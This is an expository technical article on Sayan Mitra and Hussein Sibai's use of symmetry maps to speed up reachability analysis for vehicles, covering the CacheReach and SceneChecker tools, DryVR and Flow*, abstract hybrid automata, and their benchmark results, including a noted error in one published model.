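# Sayan Mitra and Hussein Sibai on symmetry in reachability analysis and the SceneChecker tool

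## Reachable sets and the symmetry of vehicle motion

Reachability analysis is used to prove that a system that changes over time, such as a car or a drone, cannot get into a dangerous state. An analyst chooses the states in which the vehicle may start and a time limit, computes every state the vehicle could reach within that time, and checks whether any of them is dangerous. The computation takes a lot of computing time, and on a long route the analyst has to repeat it for every stretch.

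Sayan Mitra, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Hussein Sibai, his doctoral student until 2021, worked with colleagues from 2019 to 2021 on avoiding that repetition. Boeing and the US National Science Foundation funded the research. It relies on the fact that a car behaves the same way when its road is shifted or rotated, so a result for one stretch of road can be reused for many others. The group's tool CacheReach stores and reuses results. Its later tool, SceneChecker, merges similar stretches before computing anything.

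### The safety question

Planning software usually works from geometry and, as Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020) point out in *SceneChecker*, finds paths around obstacles without considering the vehicle's dynamics. Somebody still has to check that a real vehicle can follow the path safely, since it may overshoot corners and its sensors locate it only roughly.

A state is a list of numbers that describes the vehicle at one instant, for example its position and heading. Write $\xi(x,p,t)$ for the state at time $t$ of a vehicle that starts in state $x$ and follows the piece of plan $p$. This trajectory solves a differential equation $\dot\xi = f(\xi,p)$, where $f$ gives the rate of change of each number in the state. The theory requires $f$ to be Lipschitz continuous in the state (roughly, its values may not change infinitely steeply), and then each starting state has exactly one trajectory. For a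 set $X_0$ of possible starting states and a time limit $T$, the reachable set is

$$\mathrm{Reach}(X_0,p,[0,T]) = \{\xi(x,p,t) : x\in X_0,\ 0\le t\le T\}.$$

The unsafe set $U$ contains the states that the vehicle must avoid, such as all states with a position inside a wall, whatever the speed and heading. The vehicle is safe up to time $T$ exactly when $\mathrm{Reach}(X_0,p,[0,T]) \cap U = \emptyset$.

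Simulation alone cannot answer the safety question, because each run covers one starting state and $X_0$ normally contains infinitely many. For models that switch between several kinds of motion, no algorithm always stops with a correct answer, even if every quantity in the model changes at a constant rate. Sibai (2021) cites this theorem, by Henzinger and colleagues, in *Accelerating Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Symmetry*.

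Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If this set does not intersect $U$, neither does the reachable set, so the answer "safe" is correct. A method is called sound if, given its assumptions, its "safe" answers are always correct. If the over-approximation does intersect $U$, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may be able to hit the wall or the intersection may lie entirely outside the reachable set.

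The usual output is a reachtube. *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a sequence of sets $X_i$, one for each short time interval, such that $\mathrm{Reach}(X_0,p,[\tau_{i-1},\tau_i]) \subseteq X_i$. The time intervals matter when the obstacle moves.

### A route as a hybrid automaton

A vehicle with a plan moves smoothly along each segment and then switches abruptly to the next one. The standard model for this mixture is a hybrid automaton. Sibai and Mitra (2020), in *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications*, build one for a wheeled robot that drives to a rectangle of four waypoints and then around it. The state consists of the robot's position $(a,b)$ and its heading $\varphi$. Each road between waypoints is a mode, and inside a mode the robot moves according to

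$$\dot a = v\cos\varphi,\qquad \dot b = v\sin\varphi,\qquad \dot\varphi = \frac{2v}{L}\sin\alpha,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $L$ its length, and $\alpha$ the angle between its heading and the direction of the next waypoint. The robot steers harder the further it points away from its target (up to a right angle).

An edge joins each road to the road that follows it. Every edge has a guard, the set of states from which the robot may switch roads. Here the guard is the set of states with a position in a small rectangle around the waypoint and any heading. Every edge also has a reset, a rule that gives the state just after the switch. Since the robot does not jump when it changes roads, the reset leaves the state unchanged.

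Tools analyze such a route one mode at a time. They compute a reachtube for one segment, intersect it with the guard, apply the reset, and use the result as the starting set for the next segment. In this model the guard permits a switch but does not force one on entry, so every state of the tube inside the guard is a possible start.

Error builds up here because any padding that survives the intersection becomes part of the next starting set, and the next computation adds more. Sibai and colleagues write that both the error and the analysis time grow rapidly with the number of transitions. A tool can regain accuracy by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces and computing a tube for each. But halving a box of starting states along every axis turns one computation into eight if the state has three numbers and sixteen if it has four, and a plan can have hundreds of segments.

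### Flow* and DryVR

Mitra and Sibai's programs compute reachtubes by calling an existing tool, usually Flow* or DryVR, and the strength of the final guarantee depends on the tool.

Flow* needs the differential equations. Over each short time step, it encloses the solutions in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The resulting tube contains every solution of the equations.

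Mitra's group developed DryVR, which does not need equations. In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) argue that engineers rarely have clean equations. In an automatic braking system, the logic that decides when to brake is readable code, but the vehicle is modeled by a simulator with hundreds of parameters. DryVR runs the simulator from randomly drawn starting states and looks for constants $C$ and $\lambda$ such that two runs that start a distance $d$ apart are never more than $d\,C e^{\lambda t}$ apart at time $t$. After taking logarithms, linear programming can easily find these constants by fitting a straight line above a set of points, one for each pair of runs and each sampled time.

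Once it has the constants, DryVR simulates one run from the centre of a small ball of starting states and widens that run by the bound to form a tube. If the bound holds, the tube contains every trajectory that starts in the ball, so all of them are safe if the tube misses the unsafe set. If the tube touches the unsafe set but the simulated run does not, DryVR can split the ball into smaller ones and try again.

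The "if" in that argument makes the guarantee probabilistic. Fan and colleagues prove that $k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ randomly drawn points are enough to find a line that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, fails on less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, 461 points are enough. The line may still fail on some points, and their soundness theorem explicitly assumes that the learned bounds are correct.

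They also tested the bounds on 1,000 fresh runs per mode. Bounds learned from more than 10 runs held at 96% of the test points, and those learned from more than 20 held at over 99.9%. These tests are probably a better practical guide than the theorem, which assumes independent draws, because neighbouring moments of a single run are not independent. A "safe" result based on Flow* is a proof about the equations, whereas one based on DryVR is very likely right but not proven.

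### Symmetry maps

Verification researchers had used symmetry for decades. Sibai, Mokhlesi and Mitra recall in *Using Symmetry Transformations in Equivariant Dynamical Systems for their Safety Verification* that early model checkers such as Murφ, which search a program's states exhaustively, treated two states as the same if they differed only by a swap of identical components. For moving vehicles, Sibai credits Bak and colleagues with proposing to transform reachable sets by symmetry, Maidens and colleagues with using relative coordinates to speed up a proof that two vehicles do not collide, and Majumdar and colleagues with a planner that computes a family of reachable sets in advance and pieces them together while the vehicle moves.

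In the Illinois work a symmetry map is a pair $(\gamma,\rho)$. The map $\gamma$ acts on states and $\rho$ acts on modes, and for every state $x$, mode $p$ and time $t$ they satisfy

$$\gamma(\xi(x,p,t)) = \xi(\gamma(x),\rho(p),t).$$

In other words, driving first and then transforming the result puts the vehicle in the same state as transforming the start and the road and then driving. The map $\gamma$ must also be differentiable and invertible.

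Checking this directly would mean solving the differential equation, which is the expensive step that the whole exercise tries to avoid. A condition on $f$ alone is enough, however:

$$\frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial x}\,f(x,p) = f(\gamma(x),\rho(p)) \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } p.$$

The proof takes two lines. Put $y(t)=\gamma(\xi(x,p,t))$; the chain rule and then the condition give

$$\dot y = \frac{\partial\gamma}{\partial x}\,f(\xi,p) = f(\gamma(\xi),\rho(p)) = f(y,\rho(p)).$$

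So $y$ is a trajectory of mode $\rho(p)$ that starts at $\gamma(x)$, and since only one such trajectory exists, $y(t)=\xi(\gamma(x),\rho(p),t)$.

Sibai and Mitra credit the theorem to Russo and Slotine's *Symmetries, Stability, and Control in Nonlinear Systems and Networks* (2010). Russo and Slotine review the version without modes as a standard result, then turn to systems with inputs, which play the role that modes do here. Their theorems for inputs also assume that trajectories converge on one another, because the theorems concern long-run behaviour. The proof above does not need that assumption.

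### Two cars on two roads

For the waypoint-following robot, Sibai and Mitra use a map that shifts and rotates the plane. Take a segment with destination $d$, and let $\theta$ be the segment's direction, measured anticlockwise from east. A vehicle at position $q$ with heading $\varphi$ goes to

$$\gamma(q,\varphi) = \big(R_\theta(q-d),\ \varphi-\theta\big),\qquad R_\theta=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & \sin\theta\\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

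and $\rho$ treats the two endpoints of a segment in the same way, subtracting $d$ and then applying $R_\theta$. The destination lands on the origin, and the segment lies along the negative half of the horizontal axis.

For example, a car at $(0,-1)$ heads east and follows the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(10,0)$. The segment's direction is $\theta=0$, so the rotation has no effect. Subtracting the destination gives position $(-10,-1)$ and heading 0.

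A second car at $(41,20)$ heads north along the segment from $(40,20)$ to $(40,30)$, so $\theta=\pi/2$. Subtracting the destination gives $(1,-10)$, and the matrix $R_{\pi/2}$, which sends $(u,w)$ to $(w,-u)$, turns this into $(-10,-1)$. The heading becomes $\pi/2-\pi/2=0$. Both cars' segments become the segment from $(-10,0)$ to $(0,0)$.

In these coordinates the two cars are in the same state on the same road, because each is one unit to the right of its lane's centre line with ten units to go. A car at $(39,20)$ is on the left of the northbound segment, so it maps to $(-10,1)$ instead.

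The map also satisfies the condition on $f$. Rotating the velocity $(v\cos\varphi, v\sin\varphi)$ by $R_\theta$ gives $(v\cos(\varphi-\theta), v\sin(\varphi-\theta))$, which is the velocity of a robot with heading $\varphi-\theta$. The direction of the waypoint also decreases by $\theta$, so the steering angle $\alpha$ and the turning rate don't change.

A steady crosswind would break the rotational symmetry but not the translational one. Wind adds the same velocity $w$ to the vehicle everywhere, so shifting the road still makes no difference. Rotating the road changes the angle at which the wind hits the car, and the condition would then require $R_\theta w = w$, which holds only for full turns. When the vehicle is available only as a simulator, with no $f$ to inspect, Sibai and colleagues suggest testing the symmetry on sampled runs. Sibai adds that some symmetries can be identified with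 little knowledge of the model, since a vehicle's dynamics do not depend on its absolute position.

The equation for single trajectories also applies to sets. Applying $\gamma$ to each set in a reachtube for mode $p$ gives a reachtube for mode $\rho(p)$ that starts from $\gamma(X_0)$. The inverse map converts the common coordinates back to those of either road. Suppose the tube in common coordinates passes through the box with horizontal range $-6$ to $-5$ and vertical range $-1$ to $0$. That box covers $4$ to $5$ horizontally and $-1$ to $0$ vertically on the eastbound road, and $40$ to $41$ horizontally and $24$ to $25$ vertically on the northbound road.

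The car moves the same way on both roads, but the obstacles may differ, so each road still needs its own check against the unsafe set. For example, a lamp post at $(40.5, 24.5)$ is inside the northbound tube, but the eastbound car has nothing to hit at the corresponding point, $(4.5,-0.5)$, unless another post stands there.

That check and the transformation take much less work than computing a tube. According to Sibai and colleagues, the work of computing a tube with existing approaches grows exponentially with the state's dimension. If the sets in the tube are polytopes (flat-sided solids) and the map is linear, transforming the tube takes one matrix multiplication per set, and the total time grows only polynomially with the dimension.

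## Storing reachable sets and reusing them across agents

DryVR may have to compute thousands of tubes to answer one safety question, because it keeps splitting the starting set. In 2019 Sibai and colleagues added a cache to DryVR. Before computing a tube for a new piece of the starting set, the program checks whether a symmetry map turns the stored tubes into an answer. This version supported only a single mode, so it could handle two cars braking on a road but not a route with several segments.

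### A tree of tubes

The cache is a binary tree. Each node stores a box of starting states, a simulated run from the centre of the box, and the tube around that run. The root's box covers the whole starting set, and each node's two children split its box in half. Smaller boxes have tighter tubes, so the tree covers the same starting states at several levels of accuracy.

Suppose the program has one symmetry map $\gamma$ and needs an answer for a new box $K$. If the transformed root box does not contain $K$, DryVR computes a tube in the usual way. Otherwise the program works down the tree level by level and applies $\gamma$ to what it finds at each node:

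- If the transformed box does not overlap $K$, or the transformed tube misses the unsafe set, the program can skip everything below this node.
- If the transformed run starts in $K$ and hits the unsafe set, the answer is "unsafe", and the run is the proof.
- If the transformed tube touches the unsafe set but the run gives no such proof, the program moves on to the node's children, whose tubes are tighter. When the children do not cover the same part of $K$, DryVR has to compute a new tube.

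If the program finishes searching the tree without needing DryVR, $K$ is safe. Sibai and colleagues prove that this search is sound and that it returns "safe" whenever the stored tubes are enough to show that $K$ is safe.

A single map often allows little reuse. The group tried a system whose states circle the origin, with a map that shrinks the plane by 5%. The shrunken boxes could cover only one corner of the original starting set, and just one of the seven tubes came from the cache. A more general version of the algorithm therefore tries a family of maps at each node and removes from $K$ whatever it has already proved safe. However, this version has to go through the entire tree before it can give up.

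### Starting from a single point

Translations form an infinite family, but they are easy to search. Split the state into position $q$ and everything else, $r$, such as speed and heading. The rate of change depends only on $r$, so shifting the start by $c$ shifts the whole trajectory by $c$. For a box of starting states $Q\times R$ and any position $q_0$ in $Q$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Reach}(Q\times R,\,t)=\mathrm{Reach}(\{q_0\}\times R,\,t)\,\oplus\,\big((Q-q_0)\times\{0\}\big),$$

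where $\mathrm{Reach}(\cdot,t)$ contains the states reachable at exactly time $t$ and $A\oplus B$ is the set of all sums of an element of $A$ and an element of $B$.

An optimised version of the algorithm computes a tube from the single position $q_0$ and then widens it by the spread of starting positions. The widening itself adds no error because the two sides of the equation are equal.

DryVR's exponential bound can be much looser. It may allow for a growing gap between two runs, even though two cars that start a metre apart with the same speed, heading and controls stay a metre apart. To remove this overestimate, DryVR has to keep halving the box along the position axes. The optimised version never splits those axes, which removes four coordinates from the refinement for two cars.

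The measured times, in seconds, went both ways:

| Example | Symmetry | Plain DryVR | With cache | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling system | shrink by 5% | 0.54 | 1.78 | – |
| Circling system | quarter turn | 0.21 | 8.23 | – |
| Lorenz system | flip two signs | 4.63 | 33.28 | – |
| Two braking cars, small starting set | swap the cars | 34.47 | 88.35 | – |
| Two braking cars | translation | 4,034.55 | 26.28 | 1.16 |
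| Two cars at constant speed | translation | out of memory | 64.36 | 1.16 |
| One car braking, one at constant speed | translation | 1,027.18 | 80.48 | 0.39 |

For the two braking cars, plain DryVR computed 12,621 tubes, while the cached search computed only ten and obtained the rest by transforming cached tubes. All three programs correctly identified the pair with one braking car as unsafe.

Caching could save little work in the first four rows. DryVR needed only one tube to verify the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of fluid motion, from the reflected starting set, so searching a cache could only add work. Swapping the cars gave worse results. The cache from the original arrangement grew to about 20 GB, on a desktop computer that, according to Sibai, had 32 GB of memory. Searching it took so much longer than computing new tubes that the group stopped the run and tried a smaller starting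 set. Even then, the program transformed 467 tubes to answer a question that DryVR answered by computing 120 new ones.

Sibai and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to having a single map and too little refinement to offset the time spent searching, and they suggest compressing the stored tubes. The gains of more than a thousandfold came from removing position from the problem, after which one tube was enough, and caching contributed little to them.

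### One virtual road for every segment

A route needs tubes for many modes, and a group of vehicles needs them for many routes. CacheReach, which Sibai and colleagues published in 2020, uses one cache for all of them. Mokhlesi (2019), in *Proposal*, explains that building this into DryVR had become infeasible, so the group wrote a new program that treats DryVR as a replaceable part. Mokhlesi wrote the cache and the link to Flow*.

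The program needs common coordinates to compare tubes from different segments. One mode $p_v$ serves as the representative, and together with its equation of motion it forms the virtual system. For every real mode $p$, the user supplies a symmetry map $(\gamma_p,\rho_p)$ with $\rho_p(p)=p_v$ and an invertible $\gamma_p$. For vehicles that follow waypoints, $\gamma_p$ is the shift and rotation that put the two cars of the earlier example on the same road. The inverse $\gamma_p^{-1}$ turns a single tube of the virtual system into a tube for any real mode $p$.

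The aircraft in the 2020 paper steers toward its destination, and where the segment began does not affect its motion. Long and short segments can therefore share a virtual mode, although they need tubes of different durations.

To find a tube of duration $T$ for mode $p$ from the starting set $K$, CacheReach goes through these steps:

1. It maps the starting set to virtual coordinates, $K_v=\gamma_p(K)$.
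2. It fetches the smallest collection of cached tubes whose starting sets cover as much of $K_v$ as possible.
3. It cuts any tube that is too long down to $T$, but leaves the full tube in the cache. If a tube is too short, it computes the missing time from the tube's last set and stores the extended tube.
4. It computes and stores a tube for the part of $K_v$ that the cached tubes leave uncovered.
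5. It combines the tubes and maps them back with $\gamma_p^{-1}$.

Sibai describes CacheReach's cache as a grid that divides the virtual state space into cells and stores one tube per cell. In his example, an aircraft has just finished its first segment. The program intersects the tube with the guard around the waypoint and maps the result to virtual coordinates, where it overlaps eight cells. Six of them already have tubes from the first segment, so the program computes tubes only for the other two.

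The grid makes look-ups simple but less accurate. If a starting set overlaps even the corner of a cell, the look-up returns the tube for the whole cell, including trajectories from states the vehicle cannot be in. Those extra trajectories can touch an obstacle and cause a false alarm. They can also enlarge the starting set for the next segment, which then overlaps more cells. Sibai and colleagues suggest fetching only tubes whose starting sets lie entirely inside the requested one, which would reduce false alarms but also allow less reuse.

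None of this affects soundness, as long as the subroutine's tubes contain all the trajectories they should. With DryVR, however, if a learned bound fails for one cell, the error carries over to every segment that reuses that cell's tube.

### Reusing safety results

The CacheReach paper also proposes a cache for the results of safety checks. Each entry records a starting set $K'$, a duration $T'$, an unsafe set $U'$ and the result, all in virtual coordinates. A "safe" entry answers every check whose starting set lies inside $K'$, whose duration is at most $T'$ and whose unsafe set lies inside $U'$. An "unsafe" entry answers every check whose starting set contains $K'$, whose duration is at least $T'$ and whose unsafe set contains $U'$. A stored false alarm is therefore reused for these larger checks, even if a tighter tube could have shown them to be safe.

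Their Theorem 6 spells out how far a "safe" entry reaches. If the cache contains "safe" for $(K',T,U')$, then a vehicle in any mode $p$ that starts in $K$ avoids $U$ for time $T$ whenever

$$\gamma_p(K)\subseteq K' \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma_p(U)\subseteq U'.$$

There are infinitely many possible segments $p$, so one check can cover infinitely many cases. In the paper's example, an aircraft starts somewhere in the square with corners $(3,1)$ and $(4,2)$ and flies toward a waypoint at $(13.3,5)$. A mountain fills the square with corners $(11.9,5.1)$ and $(12.9,6.1)$, just beside the waypoint. If the 20-second tube misses the mountain, the aircraft is also safe on every other segment where the start and the mountain are in the same positions relative to that segment.

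Sibai and colleagues go further and infer safety for unlimited time and any number of agents, provided no new relative situation ever arises. For an aircraft that patrols a loop, this would mean that after each lap its possible states, including accumulated error, still fit inside starting sets that the program has checked. The theorem gives no way to establish this condition, and in the 2020 paper they assume it. The group's later work on merging modes includes a fixed-point check for it.

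### Checking for collisions

Other vehicles move, so CacheReach checks for collisions between agents separately. It projects two agents' tubes onto the position coordinates and looks for an overlap that both vehicles could occupy at the same time. Mokhlesi also describes enlarging the projected sets to allow for the vehicles' size.

The exact time at which a vehicle will switch segments is unknown, so for each segment the program records the earliest and latest times at which the tube meets the guard. Suppose an aircraft may switch at any time between 9 and 11 seconds. The part of its next tube that covers 3 to 4 seconds after the switch then applies to any time from 12 to 15 seconds. The program has to compare that part with everything the other aircraft could reach in that period, but it can ignore an overlap with a set that the other aircraft reaches only after 20 seconds.

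### How much time CacheReach saved

Sibai and colleagues tested one, two and three agents on two models. The first was a three-dimensional linear system whose agents followed shifted and rotated copies of an S-shaped path. The second was a nonlinear model of a fixed-wing aircraft with four state variables (speed, heading and two for position). The aircraft flew random crossing paths toward the north-east, and each switched to its next waypoint once it was within 0.5 units of the current one in each direction. The researchers used both DryVR and Flow* for the linear system but only DryVR for the aircraft, because their link to Flow* could not handle the arctangent function in the aircraft's equations.

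Every scenario ran in CacheReach both with and without the cache, so the comparison isolates the cache's effect. It does not show how CacheReach compares with DryVR or Flow* used on their own.

| Model and subroutine | Agents | Share of tubes transformed | Minutes without cache | Minutes with cache | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, DryVR | 1 | 42% | 0.062 | 0.093 | +50% |
| Linear, DryVR | 2 | 65% | 0.355 | 0.163 | −54% |
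| Linear, DryVR | 3 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.187 | −64% |
| Linear, Flow* | 1 | 33% | 0.53 | 0.387 | −27% |
| Linear, Flow* | 2 | 58% | 1.328 | 0.62 | −53% |
| Linear, Flow* | 3 | 69% | 1.5 | 0.684 | −54% |
| Aircraft, DryVR | 1 | 3% | 3.71 | 3.42 | −8% |
| Aircraft, DryVR | 2 | 20% | 10.78 | 8.2 | −24% |
| Aircraft, DryVR | 3 | 24% | 15.47 | 10.59 | −32% |

The paper's headline figure is a 64% saving in computation time for three linear agents, whose analysis took about half a minute without reuse. The November 2019 preprint by Sibai and colleagues gave the maximum saving as 66%. For three aircraft, reuse saved a smaller percentage but far more time, almost five minutes.

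Most of the difference between the models comes from how often the agents repeated one another's paths. With DryVR, CacheReach computed 90 new tubes for two linear agents and no more for three, because the third agent flew another copy of the same path and all 99 of its tubes came from the cache. On the random aircraft paths, a third agent added 584 tubes, and CacheReach had to compute about 369 of them, counting a tube that it extends as partly computed and partly transformed. Vehicles on a regular street grid would probably behave more like the linear agents.

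Whether the cache saves time also depends on how long a tube takes to compute. For the single linear agent without a cache, DryVR took about 0.04 seconds per tube and Flow* about half a second. This probably explains why the cache slowed DryVR down and sped Flow* up on the same model, since looking up and transforming a DryVR tube can take longer than computing a new one.

The times exclude the collision check because timing stops once the tubes are complete. This is a fair way to compare the two versions, since both do the same collision checking, but the saving on a full safety check would be smaller than the saving shown in the table. The number of pairs to compare also grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

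### An error in the linear model

The 64% figure has a more serious problem, which Sibai points out in his 2021 thesis: the published linear model does not have the rotational symmetry that the experiment relied on. An agent with state $x$ and waypoint $w$ moves according to $\dot x=A(x-w)$, and the paper gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1&0\\0&-2&1\\0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An agent displaced from its waypoint by $(1,0,0)$ has velocity $(-3,0,0)$ and speed 3. An agent displaced by $(0,1,0)$ has velocity $(1,-2,0)$ and speed about 2.24. The speeds would be equal if a quarter turn were a symmetry, so it is not one.

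In the thesis, Sibai replaces the matrix with a diagonal one whose entries are $-3$, $-3$ and $-1$. This matrix does have the symmetry because it acts the same way on the first two directions. But the results table is identical to the earlier one, and Sibai does not say whether the group reran the experiments. If the original runs used the published matrix, tubes that CacheReach rotated from one segment to another may not have contained the true trajectories, and "safe" answers based on them would not have proved safety.

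The timings might still be a reasonable guide to how much time caching saves on a symmetric model, since fetching and transforming a tube takes about the same work either way. But the exact figure is unreliable because the share of cached tubes depends on how the agents move. The 32% for three aircraft is safer to quote because it does not involve this matrix.

### Where the cache stops helping

CacheReach assumes that all agents have the same dynamics, so they can share a cache, and that they do not interact. If an aircraft turned away when another came close, its motion would also depend on the other's position, and a tube computed for one aircraft alone would no longer describe it. The program can therefore detect that two planned flights might collide, but it cannot verify a collision-avoidance system.

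Even when the cache already holds every tube it needs, CacheReach has to go through a route one segment at a time, looking up and transforming tubes for each. Sibai gives the work these look-ups take as a reason for trying to merge the symmetric modes before computing any tubes.

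## How SceneChecker merges symmetric segments and refines the result

Sibai and Mitra presented a method for merging modes in the same 2020 paper that describes the wheeled robot and its rectangle of waypoints. The method turns a hybrid automaton into a smaller one, called the abstract automaton, in which one mode can represent a group of symmetric modes. An existing tool then analyzes the abstract automaton. SceneChecker, which followed in 2021, can also undo part of the merging when it is too crude.

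### Building the abstract automaton

As with CacheReach, the user supplies a symmetry map $(\gamma_p,\rho_p)$ for every mode $p$. The abstract mode for $p$ is $\rho_p(p)$, and SceneChecker merges all modes that share an abstract mode. The shift and rotation from the two-car example place every segment along the negative horizontal axis, ending at the origin. The segments then differ only in length, so a plan with hundreds of segments but only three different lengths has three abstract modes.

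The edges merge too. An edge from $p$ to $p'$ becomes an edge $e_v$ from $\rho_p(p)$ to $\rho_{p'}(p')$, and the guard of $e_v$ is the union of the transformed guards of all the edges it stands for:

$$\mathrm{guard}_v(e_v)=\bigcup_{(p,p')\mapsto e_v}\gamma_p(\mathrm{guard}(p,p')).$$

The resets need more care. A real car does not jump when it reaches a waypoint, but its relative coordinates do, because the next segment has its own destination and direction. The abstract reset converts the state back to real coordinates with the old segment's map and then applies the new segment's map:

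$$\mathrm{reset}_v(x,e_v)=\{\gamma_{p'}(\gamma_p^{-1}(x)) : (p,p')\mapsto e_v\}.$$

For example, suppose every segment is ten units long and a car arrives exactly at its waypoint with heading 0. If the next road turns left by a right angle, the car's new position is $(-10,0)$ and its new heading is $-\pi/2$, since it now points to the right of its road. If the next road turns right, the position is the same but the heading is $+\pi/2$. When a plan contains both kinds of corner, the reset gives both states and the analysis has to follow both.

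### One mode or three for the rectangle

Sibai and Mitra show that the same route can have quite different abstractions. Their example is a rectangle measuring 3 by 5 units, with an approach road of length $\sqrt5$.

If the modes are the four waypoints and the symmetry is translation, every waypoint moves to the origin and only one abstract mode remains, with an edge back to itself. This automaton is small but allows behavior that the real robot cannot show. The real robot may switch anywhere in a box of 1 by 1.4 units at its first waypoint, but the later boxes are only 0.6 by 1. The union of these guards is the larger box, so the abstract robot may switch too early at every waypoint. After each switch, it can continue from any of four places around the origin, one for each side of the rectangle. It could drive north repeatedly, for example, although the real robot has to turn at every corner.

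If the modes are the five roads and the symmetry includes rotation, three abstract modes remain, one for each road length. The three edges go from the approach road to a short road, from a short road to a long one, and from a long road to a short one. The larger guard now belongs only to the first edge. The two corners that lead from a short road to a long one also have identical resets, because both turn by the same angle onto a road of the same length. The abstract robot can therefore no longer take a wrong turn. Sibai and Mitra expect the three-mode version to have the smaller reachable set and generally be faster to analyze, even though it has more modes.

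### Why "safe" carries over and "unsafe" may not

Take any run of the original automaton and transform each piece of it with the map of the segment that the vehicle is following. The result is a run of the abstract automaton:

- It starts in the abstract starting set, which is the transformed original starting set.
- Between waypoints, the symmetry equation ensures that each transformed piece is a trajectory of the abstract mode. The abstract mode's time limit is the longest limit among its segments, so there is always enough time for the whole piece.
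- At a waypoint, the real vehicle is inside the guard of its edge, so the transformed state is inside the union. The abstract reset then includes the state from which the next piece starts.

This step-by-step matching is called a forward simulation relation. If a real run hits an obstacle, the transformed run hits the transformed obstacle, so proving that no abstract run hits a transformed obstacle proves that the original is safe.

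The real vehicle may still be safe even if the abstract automaton can reach a collision. The automaton does not track which real segment the vehicle is on, so it can leave through the guard of one edge and continue with the reset of another. In the earlier example, it can turn left at a corner where the real road only turns right.

### A proof for any number of segments

Merging also makes it possible to cover routes of unlimited length. If a vehicle keeps flying north, its reachable set grows without bound in ordinary coordinates, but the vehicle may keep passing through the same states relative to its current segment.

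For each abstract mode $m$, the 2020 program stores the union $K_m$ of all starting sets it has analyzed and the union $R_m$ of the resulting reachable sets. It has reached a fixed point when the abstract starting set lies inside $K_m$ for the initial mode $m$, and every edge $(m,m')$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{reset}_v\big(R_m\cap\mathrm{guard}_v(m,m'),\,(m,m')\big)\subseteq K_{m'}.$$

From then on, every switch leads into a starting set the program has already covered. By induction on the number of segments, the stored sets contain every state the abstract automaton can reach, however long it runs. The CacheReach paper had to assume such a condition for its results over unlimited time.

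The program can then bound the vehicle's states on a segment by transforming the stored set for that segment's abstract mode. For the hundredth segment $p$, it applies $\gamma_p^{-1}$ to the stored set and can skip the 99 segments before it. The program must still check each real segment against the obstacles. For infinitely many segments, Sibai and Mitra suggest using an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical constraints, to search for a collision. Their implementation handled only finite paths.

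They tested it on an S-shaped path with 16 roads. With translation alone, the program reached a fixed point after computing five segments and obtained the other eleven by transformation. With rotation as well, it needed to compute only three. Both versions cut the time from 1.3 minutes to 0.14, but they were less accurate. On average, the starting sets for the segments were 23% larger by volume than without symmetry when the program used translation alone, and 141% larger when it also used rotation.

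This experiment used a stand-in for a real reachability tool, for speed. The stand-in simulated one run from the center of each small cell of starting states and placed boxes of the cell's size along that run. These boxes aren't guaranteed to contain every trajectory, so the results are evidence about the amount of computation and the looseness of the bounds, but they don't prove that the robot was safe.

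Sibai and Mitra (2024) add invariants in the journal version, *Symmetry-Based Abstractions for Hybrid Automata*, which appeared in May 2024. An invariant is the set of states in which a system may stay in its current mode, so it can force a switch. The 2020 automata could stay in a mode after a guard was satisfied, until time ran out. The invariant of an abstract mode is again a union of transformed invariants from the original modes. They found a speedup of about ten times for vehicles that must reach a goal without hitting anything.

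### What the user gives SceneChecker

SceneChecker reads two files. The scenario file contains the box of starting states, the segments as pairs of waypoints, a guard box for each switch, a time limit for each segment, and the obstacles as polytopes. The plan can branch and loop, whereas CacheReach accepts only a single path.

The dynamics file contains four functions. Three implement the symmetry by transforming a set of states into relative coordinates, transforming it back, and mapping a segment to its abstract mode. The fourth calls the reachability subroutine. According to its University of Illinois website, SceneChecker comes with connections to DryVR and Flow*, and users can add others.

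SceneChecker needs the time limits because of these subroutines. Sibai explains that neither DryVR nor Flow* checks for a fixed point when it analyzes a whole automaton. SceneChecker therefore does that check itself and calls the subroutine on one mode at a time, and each call needs a duration. A "safe" result covers a vehicle on each segment only up to that segment's time limit.

### Searching, splitting and starting again

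The 2020 program transformed reachable sets back to the real map and checked for collisions there. SceneChecker instead applies each segment's transformation to the obstacles around that segment, and gives each abstract mode the transformed obstacles from all its segments. It can then do the whole safety check on the abstract automaton without transforming reachable sets back.

This step introduces another kind of false alarm. In the two-car example, the lamp post beside the northbound road is at $(-5.5,-0.5)$ in relative coordinates. Suppose northbound cars always keep to the left of their lane and miss the post, while eastbound cars keep to the right and pass through the corresponding point on their own road, which is empty. After the merge, the post and the eastbound cars belong to the same mode, so the check finds a collision that can't happen on either road.

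The tool searches the abstract automaton depth first, which means that it follows one branch of the plan as far as it can before trying another. At each mode it does the following:

1. It calls the subroutine to compute a reachable set from the current starting set and compares it with the mode's obstacles.
2. If they do not overlap, it works out the starting set for each mode that can come next. It subtracts the starting states that it has already covered for that mode and searches from whatever is left.
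3. If they do overlap, and the mode stands for more than one segment, it asks for the mode to be split.
4. If they overlap and the mode stands for a single segment, splitting is impossible, so it passes the problem back to the mode before it on the current branch. The tool splits the nearest earlier mode that still stands for several segments. If there is none, it answers "unknown".

After a split, the tool discards its recorded starting sets and restarts the search. If nothing remains to search, it returns "safe". On a plan with loops, this result covers any number of laps, because the subtraction in step 2 acts as the fixed-point check.

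The published pseudocode records a starting set as covered only after the search from that set has finished. On an automaton with a loop, the search would therefore return to the same mode, find nothing recorded and continue forever. Recording the set before searching from it fixes this and keeps the method sound, because the tool answers "safe" only if every part of the search succeeds. The program itself probably records the set first, since the reported runs on plans that merged into a single looping mode did finish.

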